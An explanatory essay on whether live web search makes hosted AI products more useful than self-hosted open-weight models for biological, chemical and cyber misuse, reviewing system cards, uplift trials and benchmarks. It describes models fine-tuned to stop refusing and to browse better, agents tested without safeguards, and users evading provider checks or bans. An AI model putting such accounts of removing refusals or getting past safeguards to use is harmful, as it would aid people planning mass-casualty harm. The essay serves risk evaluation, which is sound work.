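# Live web search as an advantage of hosted AI products in misuse-relevant tasks

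## What live search adds to a language model, and how its contribution is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Some models are offered through hosted products, such as ChatGPT, which the developer runs and people use over the internet, along with the tools and safeguards the developer attaches. Others are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and modify them. A self-hosted user runs an open-weight model on hardware they own or rent.

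Many hosted products can search the web while they answer, but a downloaded model cannot until someone connects it to a source of documents. This difference matters when judging the risk of misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If search supplies much of the help a hosted product could give to someone planning harm, then released weights carry less risk than the hosted product's test results suggest. If most of the help comes from what the model already knows, or if search is easy to add, the missing search tool does little to reduce that risk.

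### Stored knowledge and retrieval

Stored knowledge is what a model can state from its parameters alone, and it ends at a cutoff date. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 for two open-weight models that the company released in August 2025, so both were over a year out of date at release. Retrieval means fetching documents during a task and adding their text to the model's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) calls the two "parametric" and "non-parametric" memory, and notes that the second has a practical advantage because people can inspect the retrieved text and replace it with newer text when the world changes.

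A closed-book test asks questions that the model must answer from stored knowledge, while an open-book test asks the same questions but supplies the relevant text. In experiments close to an open-book test, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used an off-the-shelf retrieval system to find Wikipedia text and placed it before each question, which significantly improved the smaller models' performance. Live web search is harder because the model has to find the text itself.

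### One answer, step by step

*Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model first writes a query, "claude shannon birth date". Software around the model, often called a harness, sends the query to a search index, which is a catalogue of pages prepared for fast searching. The index returns links with their titles and some text. The harness adds these to the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time), and the model writes an answer that cites the Wikipedia entry.

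One search was enough there, but harder questions also need a way to read whole pages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, reduce web search to two operations, search and visit. In a visit, a fetcher downloads a page, and the model or a helper program extracts the relevant parts. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation adds a third action, finding a passage within an open page. After each step, the model can answer, open another page, or search again with a better query. According to Anthropic, a single-fact question takes one to three searches and comparative research takes ten or more. Products such as deep research, the subject of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), repeat this loop many times.

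The model chooses whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for recent events, prices and other things that change, and answers directly on established facts and the fundamentals of science. A test run with search switched on may therefore include many questions for which the model didn't search, and on those questions neither of the runs being compared used search.

### Which parts come with the weights

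OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to call search and open functions, and published basic harness code to go with them. The downloaded models can write a query, choose among links, judge a page and decide when to stop, but the download does not include an index, a fetching service or permission to use one. The default supplier for gpt-oss is an outside company, You.com, which offers a search API (a service that lets programs query an index). Its page *OpenAI GPT OSS* explains that the service searches, retrieves pages and extracts their text once the user has obtained a key.

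Some hosted products have also relied on another company's search index. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research used Microsoft's Bing, while Google's equivalent used Google's own search and xAI's Grok combined its own crawler with privileged access to posts on X. Open-source frameworks typically used third-party engines such as Brave. So at that time some hosted products, but not all, had an index or private data that a self-hosted user could not get.

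Search is also only one of the tools in a hosted product. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent combined multi-step research with a visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to a user's files. Some of the improvement attributed to search in a score "with tools" may therefore come from the terminal.

### What search can supply, and what it cannot

Live search most clearly helps a language model with recent facts. The benchmark *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before its construction. All 11 models tested scored below 2% without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with search. Search can also find details that appeared too rarely in the training data for a model to retain, and the exact wording or figures of a document that it can reproduce only roughly from memory. It also supplies sources that the reader can check,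 which is useful because a model working from memory can state a wrong number as fluently as a right one.

The model has to judge what to search for and how to use the results. The same study tracked what agents (models that take a series of actions with tools) did after retrieving a document that supported the correct answer. The four models measured used the evidence in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. The researchers then removed the supporting documents from the collection and left the search tool working. Average scores fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% with no search at all. Some of that drop may come from agents withholding answers they could not confirm, which the score counts the same as being misled. Either way, adding search does not guarantee a better result. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, also found that the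 number of searches did not drive accuracy. Stronger models did better with fewer, better-aimed searches, and anyone who has a model's weights has that ability too.

Search also cannot retrieve unpublished results or private records, because an index holds only what someone has put online and a crawler can read. A page can also describe a laboratory technique without giving the reader the hands-on skill to perform it, which researchers call tacit knowledge.

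### Retrieval gain and replication shortfall

Two differences of scores turn all this into something measurable. Both hold the model and the questions fixed and change only the search.

- **Retrieval gain** = score with search − score without search
- **Replication shortfall** = score with hosted search − score with search the user arranged

In an invented example, a model scores 60 with hosted search, 50 with no search, and 58 with search that a user has set up. The retrieval gain is 60 − 50 = 10 points, and the replication shortfall is 60 − 58 = 2 points. The user's own search therefore recovers 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gain.

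Hosted search is an advantage only where the gain and the shortfall are both large. A self-hosted user misses little if search adds little, or if their own search already provides most of the gain, so the shortfall is small. The shortfall can be large while the gain is small only if the model scores lower with the user's own search than with none, and the user can then turn that search off. The advantage is therefore the smaller of the two numbers, which is 2 in the example.

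Measured gains vary widely with the test. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 80.1% to 80.9% with tools on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 14.9% to 19.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, gained 49.4 points from tools on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. The study counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Its tools included a Python interpreter, so search alone may account for somewhat less of the gain. BrowseComp was built to require browsing, so a gain on it is a poor guide to the gain on a biology task that textbooks already cover.

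#### Contamination

Part of a retrieval gain can also come from contamination, which inflates a score because the model found the test's answers in its training data or online. OpenAI gives the example of hacking competitions, in which a model must break into a deliberately weak system to obtain a secret string. A model with a browser may find a published solution and copy the string.

Wang and colleagues looked for leaked answers in medical tests, using Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight agent. Web search raised its accuracy on MedMCQA by almost 15 points, from 72.47% to 87.34%, but for nearly a quarter of the questions the agent had retrieved a page containing both the question and its answer. On MedQA, where leaks were much rarer, the gain was about 2 points. They estimate that leaks found during search inflated scores by up to 4% across the tests they studied. Contaminated training data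 has the opposite effect, because it raises the score without search and makes search look less useful than it is.

If a genuine answer to a dangerous question is on a public page, finding it is the help that search gives, so a misuse test ought to count it. Finding the test's answer key distorts the result, because real tasks don't come with one.

#### Measuring the shortfall

The shortfall is harder to measure. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) offer a usable template in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*. They kept the model (GPT-5.4), instructions and page fetcher the same and changed only the search API. The model answered 25 of 100 hard questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. The uncertainty on each difference is about nine questions in either direction, so the study does not show that the services are interchangeable and could not have detected a shortfall of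 2 points. A direct measurement would also need to include a hosted search tool, which the study did not test.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the choice of search system can also matter a great deal. It gave models a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and varied only the search method. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer one that matches meaning. Someone running their own model with a poor search system could therefore lose about 14 points, even if the collection contained every relevant document.

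#### The gap between models

The gap between a strong hosted model and a weaker open one is a third quantity, though headline comparisons often conflate it with the other two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the open model scores 45 with the same self-arranged search that gave the hosted model 58. The hosted product's full lead is 60 − 45 = 15 points, of which 2 come from search and 13 from the model.

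Real cases can be as lopsided. When Chen and colleagues gave both models the same BM25 retriever, Search-R1, an open model trained to search, scored 3.86% and GPT-5 scored 55.9%, so none of the 52-point gap came from a better search tool. The gap between open and hosted models had narrowed by May 2026, at least on recent facts. When *LiveBrowseComp* gave all its models the same search tools, GPT-5.4 led with 43.2%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 38.3%.

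### Tests of a model and trials with people

These scores measure a model working alone, whereas uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents differences in how the term is used. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute links the term to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next.

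The open web is the natural comparison for misuse, since anyone planning harm already has a search engine. In an internet-only baseline, the comparison group may search the web but may not use language models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, applied this rule and had participants use Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI-written summaries. The rule is getting harder to enforce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that AI now reaches such groups through search engines and AI-written pages. If this AI content helps the comparison group, the measured uplift will be too small.

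How much search can add depends on the baseline. Nobody has web access in a closed-book test, but both groups do in a trial where participants can browse. Someone using an offline model can look up a page and paste in the text, which is slower than automatic retrieval but often good enough. A model's gain from retrieval may therefore overstate what live search adds for a person with a browser.

A model's score when tested alone can also differ from the score people get when using it. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o alone beat the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points on average. When people used the two models, the gap fell to 9 points in one version of the experiment and 5 in the other. Users left out parts of the question and sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes. How well a model did alone on a question only weakly predicted how much it improved people's answers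 (a correlation of about 0.26). Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so a better search tool might not help a user who does not know what to ask.

The two designs thus measure different things. A test of the model alone can easily isolate the effect of search by switching it on and off over thousands of questions. A trial shows whether the difference remains when a person uses the model, and hands-on skill can only be assessed by watching people do laboratory work. Researchers disagree about how to run such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a strict statistical threshold (0.005) for claiming a new causal effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis tests make little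 sense here and that studies should describe how AI changes what people do. Description may well be the better way to learn about laboratory skill, but it cannot measure a replication shortfall. That requires one group with hosted search, another with self-arranged search, and enough people in each to detect a modest difference. Zhang and colleagues had 57 participants in all, and describe earlier uplift studies as having had eight to ten.

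## Three positions on whether hosted search is an advantage

Whether hosted search gives someone planning harm an advantage depends on how much search improves a model's help and how much of that improvement they would lose by using downloaded weights with their own search tool. Some people think both amounts are large, at least in biology. Others agree that search adds danger but argue that anyone can connect a search tool to downloaded weights. A third group doubts that search adds much, though its members give different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

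Hardly any of the people quoted below set out to settle whether hosted search is an advantage. Most were deciding whether to launch a product or release a model, or arguing about someone else's decision, and their views on search are evident from what they tested and how they justified it.

### Search makes the hosted product more dangerous

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. It was the first OpenAI product to receive that label, according to *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025). A model counts as High in this area if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets these levels, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions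 of dollars in economic damage.

The best evidence that search mattered comes from outside testing reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Eight members of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, tried a "helpful-only" version of the agent, without the usual refusals. They found it roughly as good as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks where finding and comparing several sources made little difference, but better on tasks where retrieval mattered. They thought this gave it "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Two SecureBio virologists noticed that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle a request with many parts, from background reading to practical advice, in one go. Seven other experts, invited separately by OpenAI,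 thought it might reduce days of research to minutes.

Weights on their own can't reach those publications.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision against people who think models only repeat what a search would turn up. In a post that Nolan quotes, Barak wrote that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones, so security depends more on knowledge and laboratory skills being scarce. An agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to a subject expert's.

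This answers the sceptics well, but it doesn't quite support the claim that hosted search is the source of the danger. If an agent offers more than a search engine would, the extra help comes from how the model uses the results or from what it learned in training, and anyone with comparable weights has that too.

### Did search drive OpenAI's decision?

OpenAI's decision to treat the agent as High only partly supports the view that hosted search is an advantage, because its explanation doesn't single out search or any other tool. OpenAI described the agent as an incremental improvement over earlier models that were "already on the cusp" of High. It wrote that each recent step might look minor in isolation, but that together such steps could carry a model over the threshold. It had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold, and called the decision precautionary.

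OpenAI's earlier products support the same conclusion. Deep research had offered customers web search since February 2025 without a High label, and o3 had a browser in several of the tests in which OpenAI compared it with the agent. So web access alone had not been enough for a High label. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent scored no higher than earlier models even with browsing on.

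*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, goes further. Its author found the agent's results on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests similar to those of past models such as o3, and thinks OpenAI had never ruled out dangerous capabilities in those models either. If so, the new label reflects OpenAI's choice of threshold more than any increase in danger.

SecureBio's finding is still some evidence that search helps, because the improvement it saw was on tasks that need retrieval. Most likely, stored knowledge and reasoning had already brought OpenAI's models close to the threshold, and search, together with a model better trained to use it, provided much of the remaining improvement. OpenAI did not say whether it would have given the same label to the agent without a browser.

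### Anyone can attach a search tool

The following month OpenAI released gpt-oss, this time with no control over how people would use the model. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. Although people would download the weights without a search tool, the researchers assumed that an adversary would have a browser and trained the model further to use one well, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves scores on tests of biological risk.

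The researchers didn't count the missing search tool as a safeguard because they took the retrieval gain seriously. They placed gpt-oss below o3 overall, even with the browser and the extra training, and placed o3 below High. This ranking contributed to the decision to release the model, though it is less reassuring to anyone who shares the AI Lab Watch author's doubts about o3. The researchers also gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already get, but warned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels even if each one added little.

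Other writers on open-weight risk start from the developer's loss of control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can easily disable any safety tool outside the model, and can fine-tune the model itself to add harmful capabilities. Nobody can monitor its use centrally. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise notes that once people have the weights, they can run the model where the developer can't see it. These arguments are mostly about safeguards, but they also apply to search, because a developer that controls neither the software around a model nor the computer it runs on can't stop users from connecting it to a search tool.

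The developer also cannot take the weights back. A model released today may still be in use in two years, with whatever search services exist by then, so a test that uses today's tools, or none, may underestimate the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a change in the setting where a model runs can significantly alter its risk even if its capabilities stay the same. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, produced the framework jointly.

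"Anyone" is an exaggeration. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. But that budget is for further training, and gpt-oss was already trained to use a browser before its release. Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and skill. That limits who can run the model, but someone who can run it can presumably run a search tool as well.

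This position is weaker on quality, because attaching search to a model isn't the same as matching hosted search, and most of these writers don't address the difference. Wallace and colleagues did look for some outside evidence of what browsing could do for an open model. They tested Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted product that reportedly ran on DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. The product shows that a company can build a research tool around weights that someone else trained. But Perplexity is a search company, so its product is a poor guide to what one person could build.

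### Search adds little

One argument that search adds little is that the expertise is already in the weights. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that models absorb scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology during training. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models had already learned enough by 2024 to guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They questioned three models from that year, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about a virology task and judged the guidance accurate.

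An earlier hackathon led to a similar warning. *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* reports that a version of Llama-2-70B, which the organisers had tuned to remove its safeguards, gave some participants nearly all the key information they had been told to look for. However, the organisers compared it with the original model, so the results can't show how far the participants would have got with a search engine.

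The usual objection is that expertise includes tacit knowledge, which people don't write down. Brent and McKelvey think assessors rely on this barrier too much. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and argue that models can put into words what makes such projects succeed. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggests in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call knowledge tacit because they can't hold so much scattered information in their heads without years of experience. A model can hold it, so if he is right, much of what looks like practical wisdom is already in the weights.

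All of this supports the claim that models know a great deal, but none of it measures the retrieval gain.

Other sceptics think the main obstacle is physical. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, set out this case without fully accepting it. Some tacit knowledge is "somatic", meaning people acquire it by doing the work, and neither multiple-choice questions nor written planning exercises capture it. Virologists also stress the need for well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg quote Norwood (2025), who wrote that "you cannot get away from the need for iterative testing" in the real world.

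A broader version of the argument is about motive. Transformer notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told the outlet that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them.

The experts OpenAI invited to try ChatGPT agent thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

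Ho and Berg reply that expert virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Anthropic adds that in a small pilot with basic laboratory tasks, even participants with only internet access did surprisingly well.

Both kinds of sceptic doubt that hosted search is much of an advantage, but they disagree about how dangerous the model itself is. If Brent and McKelvey are right, a downloaded model is dangerous even without a search tool, whereas if laboratory work is the real barrier, neither the model nor the search tool matters very much.

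### The footnote in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make another argument for scepticism in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*. They studied data filtering, which means removing documents on hazardous subjects before training a model. They found that a filtered model could still use such information if its input included the relevant text, and they warn that retrieval may undermine filtering wherever harmful information is easy to find. But they qualify this warning in the footnote, writing that where a search tool can supply what the model lacks, the model is "likely to offer limited uplift", because people could use the tool directly.

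*Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the bioterrorism case against open models, relies on a similar idea. Its "substitutionary principle" is that bioweapons risk is evidence against releasing weights only if models provide information that people can't get by other means.

Step by step, the footnote's argument runs as follows:

1. A filtered model lacks some hazardous information, but a search tool finds a document that contains it.
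2. The person who gave the model that tool can use it too.
3. That person could therefore have found the same document without the model.
4. Uplift is what the model adds to the person's other resources, so the uplift is small.

The third step is a little shaky, because a novice may not know what to type. The fourth also depends on the assumption that having a document is as good as having a model that has read it, but a person can find a document without being able to use it.

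The study's test can't distinguish between these positions. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked for questions that nonexperts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. For such questions, the footnote's claim is almost guaranteed to be right, because anyone with the abstract has the answer and the model saves them a few minutes of reading.

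Real projects rarely depend on a single abstract. Someone has to notice that two papers disagree, decide which one applies, and work out why a first attempt failed. Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help in real time when a person gets stuck. Götting, speaking to Transformer, contrasts typing a question and getting a synthesis with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

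O'Brien and colleagues were writing about small models that had learned little about the subject. Such a model may be able to copy an answer out of a paragraph but not make use of many conflicting papers. If so, a person with a search engine loses little by doing without the model. The argument is much weaker for a large model that reasons well, knows general biology and lacks only a few facts, because it can make sense of conflicting papers that a novice can't.

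Still, rejecting the footnote doesn't show that hosted search is an advantage. A capable model with a search tool does better than a person searching alone, but a self-hosted user may be able to have both the model and the tool. The objection mostly supports the position that anyone can attach a search tool.

### Where they disagree

The most basic disagreement is over how much retrieval helps, and the answer probably varies with the task. SecureBio found that it helped when the agent had to find and combine publications, but made little difference elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues blocked pages containing the solutions to their hacking challenges and found that browsing seldom helped their model. But the weights of a model trained last year can't contain information about a software flaw that became public last week. Search could therefore matter a great deal for one kind of harm and hardly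 at all for another.

People also disagree about whether a person can do the searching instead. The answer must depend on the person's expertise. A trained biologist with a browser may lose only time, while a novice may not know which results to trust or what to do with a good answer. Trials with an internet-only baseline provide direct evidence on this question.

OpenAI's worst-case study in effect treated the replication shortfall as small. The sceptics can ignore the shortfall because they think there is little to replicate. None of the works discussed here measured it, but it should be small if search companies sell self-hosted users much the same search service that hosted products use.

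The last disagreement is about whether providers can see and refuse dangerous searches. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent without refusals, but customers get a version with safeguards. OpenAI scans their messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers, blocks certain websites, and bans people who try to use the agent to create a biological threat. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, in The New York Times, covers a long Anthropic report on misuse of its models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers could also limit access to databases of dual-use knowledge to trusted users. The AI Lab Watch author is less convinced that safeguards will work, and expects that sophisticated users may get past them and that banned users can open new accounts.

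A self-hosted user avoids all of the model developer's checks. Even with a worse search tool, they might get more harmful help than a customer of the hosted product, because nothing refuses the request. But if the tool is a search API, another company receives the queries and may be able to read or reject them.

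## Biology and chemistry tests with search switched on and off

In early 2025 OpenAI measured the gain from retrieval directly by testing deep research on biology questions with its browser on and off. The model behind deep research was an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for browsing, so any large benefit from search on biology questions should have shown up in this test. The results, published that February, are old for this field but still about the cleanest evidence available.

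### Deep research with and without its browser

OpenAI tested the version it released and a research version that lacked the final safety training. The scores below are for the released version, except for the tacit knowledge test, for which OpenAI did not specify a version.

| Test | Task | Without browser | With browser | Stated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Fix an error in a published lab procedure | 27% | 28% | 1 point |
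| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshoot lab procedures in short answers | not stated | not stated | 2 points |
| WMDP Biology | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 87% | 90% | 3 points |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 68% or 72% | 72% or 68% | 4 points |
| Virology troubleshooting | Work out why a virology experiment failed | not stated | 55% | not stated |

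Each of the 108 questions in ProtocolQA Open-Ended introduces a serious error into a common published procedure, describes the result, and asks for a fix. Nineteen scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42%. Deep research answered little more than a quarter of the questions correctly, and browsing raised its score by about one question.

That gain is surprisingly small, since the original procedures were published and a model with a browser could in principle have found one and compared it with the altered text. OpenAI took the small difference as a sign that contamination had little effect. By the same reasoning, legitimate help from the web also had little effect.

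The gain on BioLP-Bench is about as hard to tell from zero. It has 800 questions, but they come from only 11 procedures, so they provide less independent evidence than the number suggests. The research version without a browser was one of the two top scorers, alongside the released version with one.

OpenAI's results for the tacit knowledge test contradict each other. OpenAI gives the scores "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%, in that order, which would mean that browsing made the model worse, but a few sentences later it reports a 4-point gain from browsing. Most likely the two scores are in the wrong order, but the text alone isn't enough to be sure. The discrepancy matters little because the test has only 60 questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If it was the same size in 2025, 4 points is two or three questions.

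The small size of the tests limits most of these comparisons. If the 108 ProtocolQA questions are treated as a sample of all the questions OpenAI might have asked, a score of 28% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points in either direction. Using the same questions with search on and off narrows the margin on the difference, but probably not enough to distinguish a 1-point difference from no difference. OpenAI's own error ranges cover variation between the model's attempts at a fixed set of questions, not the choice of questions, and the company warns that the ranges can be too narrow for small sets.

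WMDP Biology has 1,520 questions, so a gain of 3 points is about 46 more correct answers, which is unlikely to be luck. However, the benchmark is public, and OpenAI could not rule out that the model had read online discussion of it. The score was also close to the maximum, which limits how far any tool could raise it.

The virology test is the best evidence in the card that search helps. It has 350 questions from SecureBio, and their answers were not online. OpenAI wrote that browsing improved performance because the model found useful information, but did not give the size of the improvement in its discussion. With a browser, the research version scored 62% and the released version scored 55%. That 7-point gap, which came from a change in the final stage of training, is larger than the stated gain from browsing on any test. OpenAI also reported that the 62% was 21 points above GPT-4o, an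 older model, but that lead includes the effect of all other improvements between the two models.

Another test required long written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat. The released version refused to help. The research version, without a browser, scored above 20% on every stage. Wallace and colleagues later put the expert baseline at about 20% on what appears to be the same test. If the scoring was comparable, a model with no search tool had reached expert level on the test closest to actual misuse, at least for written answers.

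There is almost no chemistry data to report. OpenAI tested deep research on the chemistry questions from WMDP but left the results out of the system card. Its more recent cards focus on biology because biological threats could be more severe, and they include no chemistry test with search on and off. Search may well affect chemistry results as it does biology results, since much of chemistry is also in textbooks and papers, but this is a guess.

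On the four tests with a stated gain, the same model without search would have scored at most about 4 points lower, so hosted search could not have had a larger advantage than that over any alternative. This limit applies to short questions with fixed answers. It doesn't apply to tasks that require finding and combining several publications, on which SecureBio's testers thought ChatGPT agent had improved.

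### What browsing did for gpt-oss

Six months later, OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss seemed to reach a different conclusion. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who could collect specialist data and train the model further, but could not build a comparable one from scratch. They played this role themselves, training gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, browse better and answer biology questions, and then gave it four tests.

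The four tests were ProtocolQA, the tacit knowledge test, Gryphon Free Response and TroubleshootingBench, which was new. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about creating a threat, and the released gpt-oss scored zero on it because it always refused. After the extra training, gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on the tacit knowledge test and below it on the other three. It was still much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

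The researchers attributed most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, but they didn't say how much each had contributed. They mentioned this while explaining why similar training had done little for hacking tasks. Gryphon Free Response was the only test on which the released model refused often, so removing refusals can't have done much for the other three. Any improvement on those tests most likely came from the browser and the practice in using it. But the researchers also credit increased biological capability elsewhere in the paper, so the specialist training may have contributed.

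Comparisons with other open-weight models are of limited help because they don't separate the effect of browsing from that of extra training. In its charts for gpt-oss, OpenAI (2025) compared models that had browsing (gpt-oss, o3 and o4-mini) with models that did not (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The last three also had no extra training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison underestimated them. They also compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, to the same three models and found that on most tests at least one of them already scored about as well. Some of the lead that gpt-oss had in its worst-case form must therefore have come from browsing or the extra training, but this second comparison removes both at once.

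SecureBio ran a fairer comparison, because it gave DeepSeek R1-0528 a browser too. It used its own four tests, which covered dangerous human pathogens, standard molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the specially trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with browsing.

So someone who connected a browser to already public weights could score within about 5 points of the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI's researchers could produce. The true gap may have been smaller. OpenAI noted that the software connecting DeepSeek to the browser introduced some uncertainty, and a model may do badly with a search tool it hasn't practised with. Self-hosted users face this problem as well as evaluators. The gap of 3 to 5 points also doesn't show how far replication fell short, because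 the model, its training and its search software all differed.

### Why TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench after outside experts had reviewed its plans for testing gpt-oss. Scientists with PhDs wrote out lab procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps. They wrote three questions about each procedure, introducing a realistic mistake and describing what went wrong. The test has 52 procedures and 156 questions.

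Keeping the procedures off the web matters because a model with a browser could otherwise look up the original, compare it with the altered version and answer correctly without understanding the experiment. OpenAI tried to prevent this on ProtocolQA by blocking certain websites, including a public repository of laboratory procedures. A classifier also flagged runs in which the model seemed to have cheated, and people reviewed them. The block list could still have missed other sites that carried the procedures.

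A person whose experiment has failed can look up the original procedure, and for a common method this may be the most useful thing search offers. A test that blocks the repository, or uses procedures that were never in it, leaves the model with only general background reading. Such a test is a better measure of how well the model reasons, but it probably understates how much search would help with a standard published method. It is more realistic for procedures that a laboratory has adapted over the years without publishing the changes.

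Twelve experts answered one question per procedure, and OpenAI set its threshold at the group's 80th percentile score, 36.4%. Every model OpenAI tested in August 2025 scored below that threshold, with o3 coming closest.

### Can both findings be right?

Wallace and colleagues say browsing "substantially improves" results on biological risk tests, which is a strong description of the 1 to 4 point gains in the deep research system card. They cite OpenAI's launch post for deep research and the system card for o3 and o4-mini instead, so they may have had other results in mind.

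They may also have been thinking of the virology test, where OpenAI did say browsing helped. Small gains also look larger when a score is already high. On WMDP Biology, the browser cut the share of wrong answers from 13% to 10%, eliminating nearly a quarter of the model's mistakes. That reasoning doesn't apply to ProtocolQA, where the model still got 72% of the questions wrong.

The gain from search may depend on how much the model already knows. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while o4-mini answered 23.4%. OpenAI attributed the difference to size, since smaller models store less knowledge. It also said that looking things up tends to reduce this kind of error. It had also filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data. A browser could easily do more for such a model than for deep research, which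 ran on a version of o3. If so, results from large hosted models would understate how much self-hosted users need search, because many of those users run smaller models.

The effect of training is also easy to confuse with the effect of the tool. The deep research card compares one trained model with its browser on and off. The gpt-oss study compares a model before and after training that included practice with a browser. Such training might make a model more persistent or better at weighing evidence, and the model would keep those gains with the browser off. In the gpt-oss results, the gains would look like an effect of browsing, but an on/off comparison would not detect them.

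Differences in the models' stored knowledge and training probably explain most of the conflict between these results, though nobody has published the figures that would confirm it. Running the specially trained gpt-oss again without its browser would show how much of its improvement came from search. For a large model answering short questions, the best estimate of the gain from search is still 1 to 4 points. OpenAI hasn't published enough evidence to justify the word "substantially", except perhaps in virology.

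### Scores from 2026

Comparisons with search on and off became rarer after OpenAI's deep research. ChatGPT agent could always browse, so OpenAI had no version without a browser to compare it with. In its written results for 2026 models, OpenAI gives scores for each biology test but no scores with search off.

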